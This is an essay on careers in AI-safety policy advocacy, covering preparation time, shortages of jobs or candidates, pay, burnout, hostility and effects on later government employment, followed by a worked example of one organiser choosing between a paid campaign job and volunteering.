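The less time remains to influence AI laws, the more a year of preparation must improve a campaigner's work to be worthwhile. If campaigners have four years to influence the most important laws, someone who spends one of them preparing must be a third more effective in the other three to make up for the lost year. If only two years remain, she must be twice as effective in the second. 80,000 Hours thinks the next few years may be especially important, so its advice makes most sense for people with no relevant experience, who could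 plausibly double their effectiveness.

It also suggests meeting as many people who work in the field as possible. One expert it consulted would rather see a newcomer meet 50 people in Washington than write 50 pages. A newcomer who can't afford the trip could start in a state capital.

BlueDot Impact suggests that people ask which audiences they can reach that existing groups can't. A nurse who is active in her union might do more there than as the fifth press officer at an AI nonprofit, and she wouldn't have to change jobs. It also tells people to check what others are already doing, and to ask themselves whether they are working to get a law passed soon or to change opinion more slowly.

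### Too few posts or too few people

Advisers say the field lacks advocates, yet an experienced British lobbyist could find hardly any suitable jobs. Funders should pay for training if they think the shortage is of advocates, or for salaries if they think it is of jobs.

PauseAI's volunteer applications show that many people with little or no experience in the field are interested in the work. Frame's first round had at least 13 applicants for each place. Applying takes little effort, so these numbers don't show how many applicants would be good at the work, but groups are probably not short of people willing to try.

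Skilled people seem harder to find. 80,000 Hours has heard that advocacy organisations sometimes struggle to find great candidates, and GovAI lists communications and policy engagement staff among the most sought-after in AI governance. But employers in most fields say something similar, and neither organisation says how many jobs are unfilled. Salaries are slightly better evidence of a shortage. A group that offers an organiser $150,000 or more, with health insurance for the whole family, presumably doubts that it could get the right person for PauseAI's pay. The high cost of living in New York and San Francisco explains part of the difference.

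Location probably explains the lobbyist's difficulty. Nearly all the well-paid posts are in the United States, and a lobbyist whose contacts are in British ministries has little to offer a campaign in Washington. The lobbyist also seems to have been looking before Irreplaceable began hiring.

Employers and candidates may also fail to find each other. *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, an announcement from August 2026, reports that roughly half the people who got jobs through the organisation's searches had never been in its database of candidates. If professional headhunters miss so many suitable people, a campaign with three staff will miss more. Groups that hire mostly through friends could reach some of these people by advertising every post and sending the notice to unions, charities and political parties.

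Most likely, Britain lacks funded posts, while American campaigns have money for senior organisers but too few candidates they trust. Beginners lack posts in both countries. Employers could easily test this by publishing how many people applied for each job, how long it stayed open and how many finalists they would have been happy to hire. If they usually had three good finalists, money for salaries would help more than another fellowship.

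### Money, strain and hostility

Campaign jobs are often insecure, because contracts can be short and employers can run out of money, as the Center for AI Policy did. People with savings or a partner's income can take these jobs more easily, which probably narrows the range of people who campaign. One forum commenter thinks career advisers should be more hesitant to recommend AI safety work to anyone it could push into financial hardship.

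The evidence on burnout is mostly anecdotal. The maker of Siliconversations says YouTube can be a very lonely career, especially at the start, and thinks a programme like Frame makes burnout less likely. Organisers have more company but can end up keeping a whole group going by themselves. Advocates of every kind also have to accept that they will rarely know whether they made a difference. Starting part-time, or having a second leader for a local group, reduces the strain with little downside.

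Campaigners should also expect some hostility. 80,000 Hours warns about cynicism and intimidation from opponents, and Humans in Control wanted a grassroots director who understood the security needs of a politically sensitive organisation. At PauseCon, Connor Leahy told volunteers that a congressional aide had asked whether he was one of "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy replied that pausing alone would obviously be foolish and that he wanted an international deal, which apparently made the aide hesitate. A prepared answer helps with this kind of hostility but not with threats, and small volunteer groups rarely have anyone assigned to handle those.

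### Whether campaigning closes other doors

80,000 Hours says that moving from government into advocacy is typically easier than moving back. Consistent with this, PauseAI preferred candidates with experience in government or lobbying when it advertised for a policy director. A former official gives a campaign credibility, but a civil service has to look impartial and may worry about hiring someone who recently led a march. Government employers also look at applicants' social media, so anyone who may want such a job should assume an interviewer will read their posts.

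Saying that AI might kill everyone doesn't seem to disqualify people from research jobs. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that it might and that "we need to slow down", and Irreplaceable quoted him in its campaign. He already had his job, though, and a company may be less willing to hire an applicant who has condemned its staff by name. A MIRI employee visited PauseCon, but that shows only that one sympathetic employer accepted it.

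Tactics probably matter more to employers than the subject of the campaign. A lawful march is easy to explain at an interview, but an arrest for blocking a company's doors is more serious because background checks for government jobs often cover arrests. Anyone thinking of joining a group such as Stop AI should decide beforehand whether they could accept losing the option of a government job.

### One organiser's choice

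Suppose an organiser in Ohio has spent eight years running campaigns for a tenants' union. She earns $70,000 and has enough savings to live on for four months. Humans in Control offers her a full-time job at $75,000. She could also keep her current job and give five hours a week to an existing PauseAI US group, or spend those hours starting a group in a town that has none. All the figures below are invented except the job's salary range. The unit is an hour of work as good as hers.

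- **The job** gives the campaign 1,920 hours a year (40 hours a week for 48 weeks). If she turned it down, somebody else would do it. If the runner-up would achieve 80% as much, she adds the other 20%, or 384 hours.
- **Volunteering** adds 240 hours (5 × 48), because nobody else would have done that work.
- **Starting a group** takes the same 240 hours. If it succeeds, eight volunteers each give three hours a month, or 288 hours a year between them. With a 50% chance of success and a life of three years, that is 432 hours on average. If an hour of a new volunteer's time is worth half of hers, it is 216.

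The job adds far more than volunteering if the runner-up is much weaker than she is. If the runner-up would achieve 95% as much, she adds only 96 hours by taking it, and either unpaid option is better. Her decision therefore depends partly on the disputed question of whether the field is short of people or jobs. She can get a rough answer by asking the employer how many other finalists it would gladly have hired.

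She should also ask how many months of salary the employer has in the bank. If it has a year's worth, the job is a reasonable risk for someone with four months' savings, but if it has only three months' worth, she would do better to keep her present job and volunteer until the funding is safer. If she then decides to start a group, she should look for a second leader before the first meeting, because the estimate of 432 hours depends on the group continuing after she leaves.
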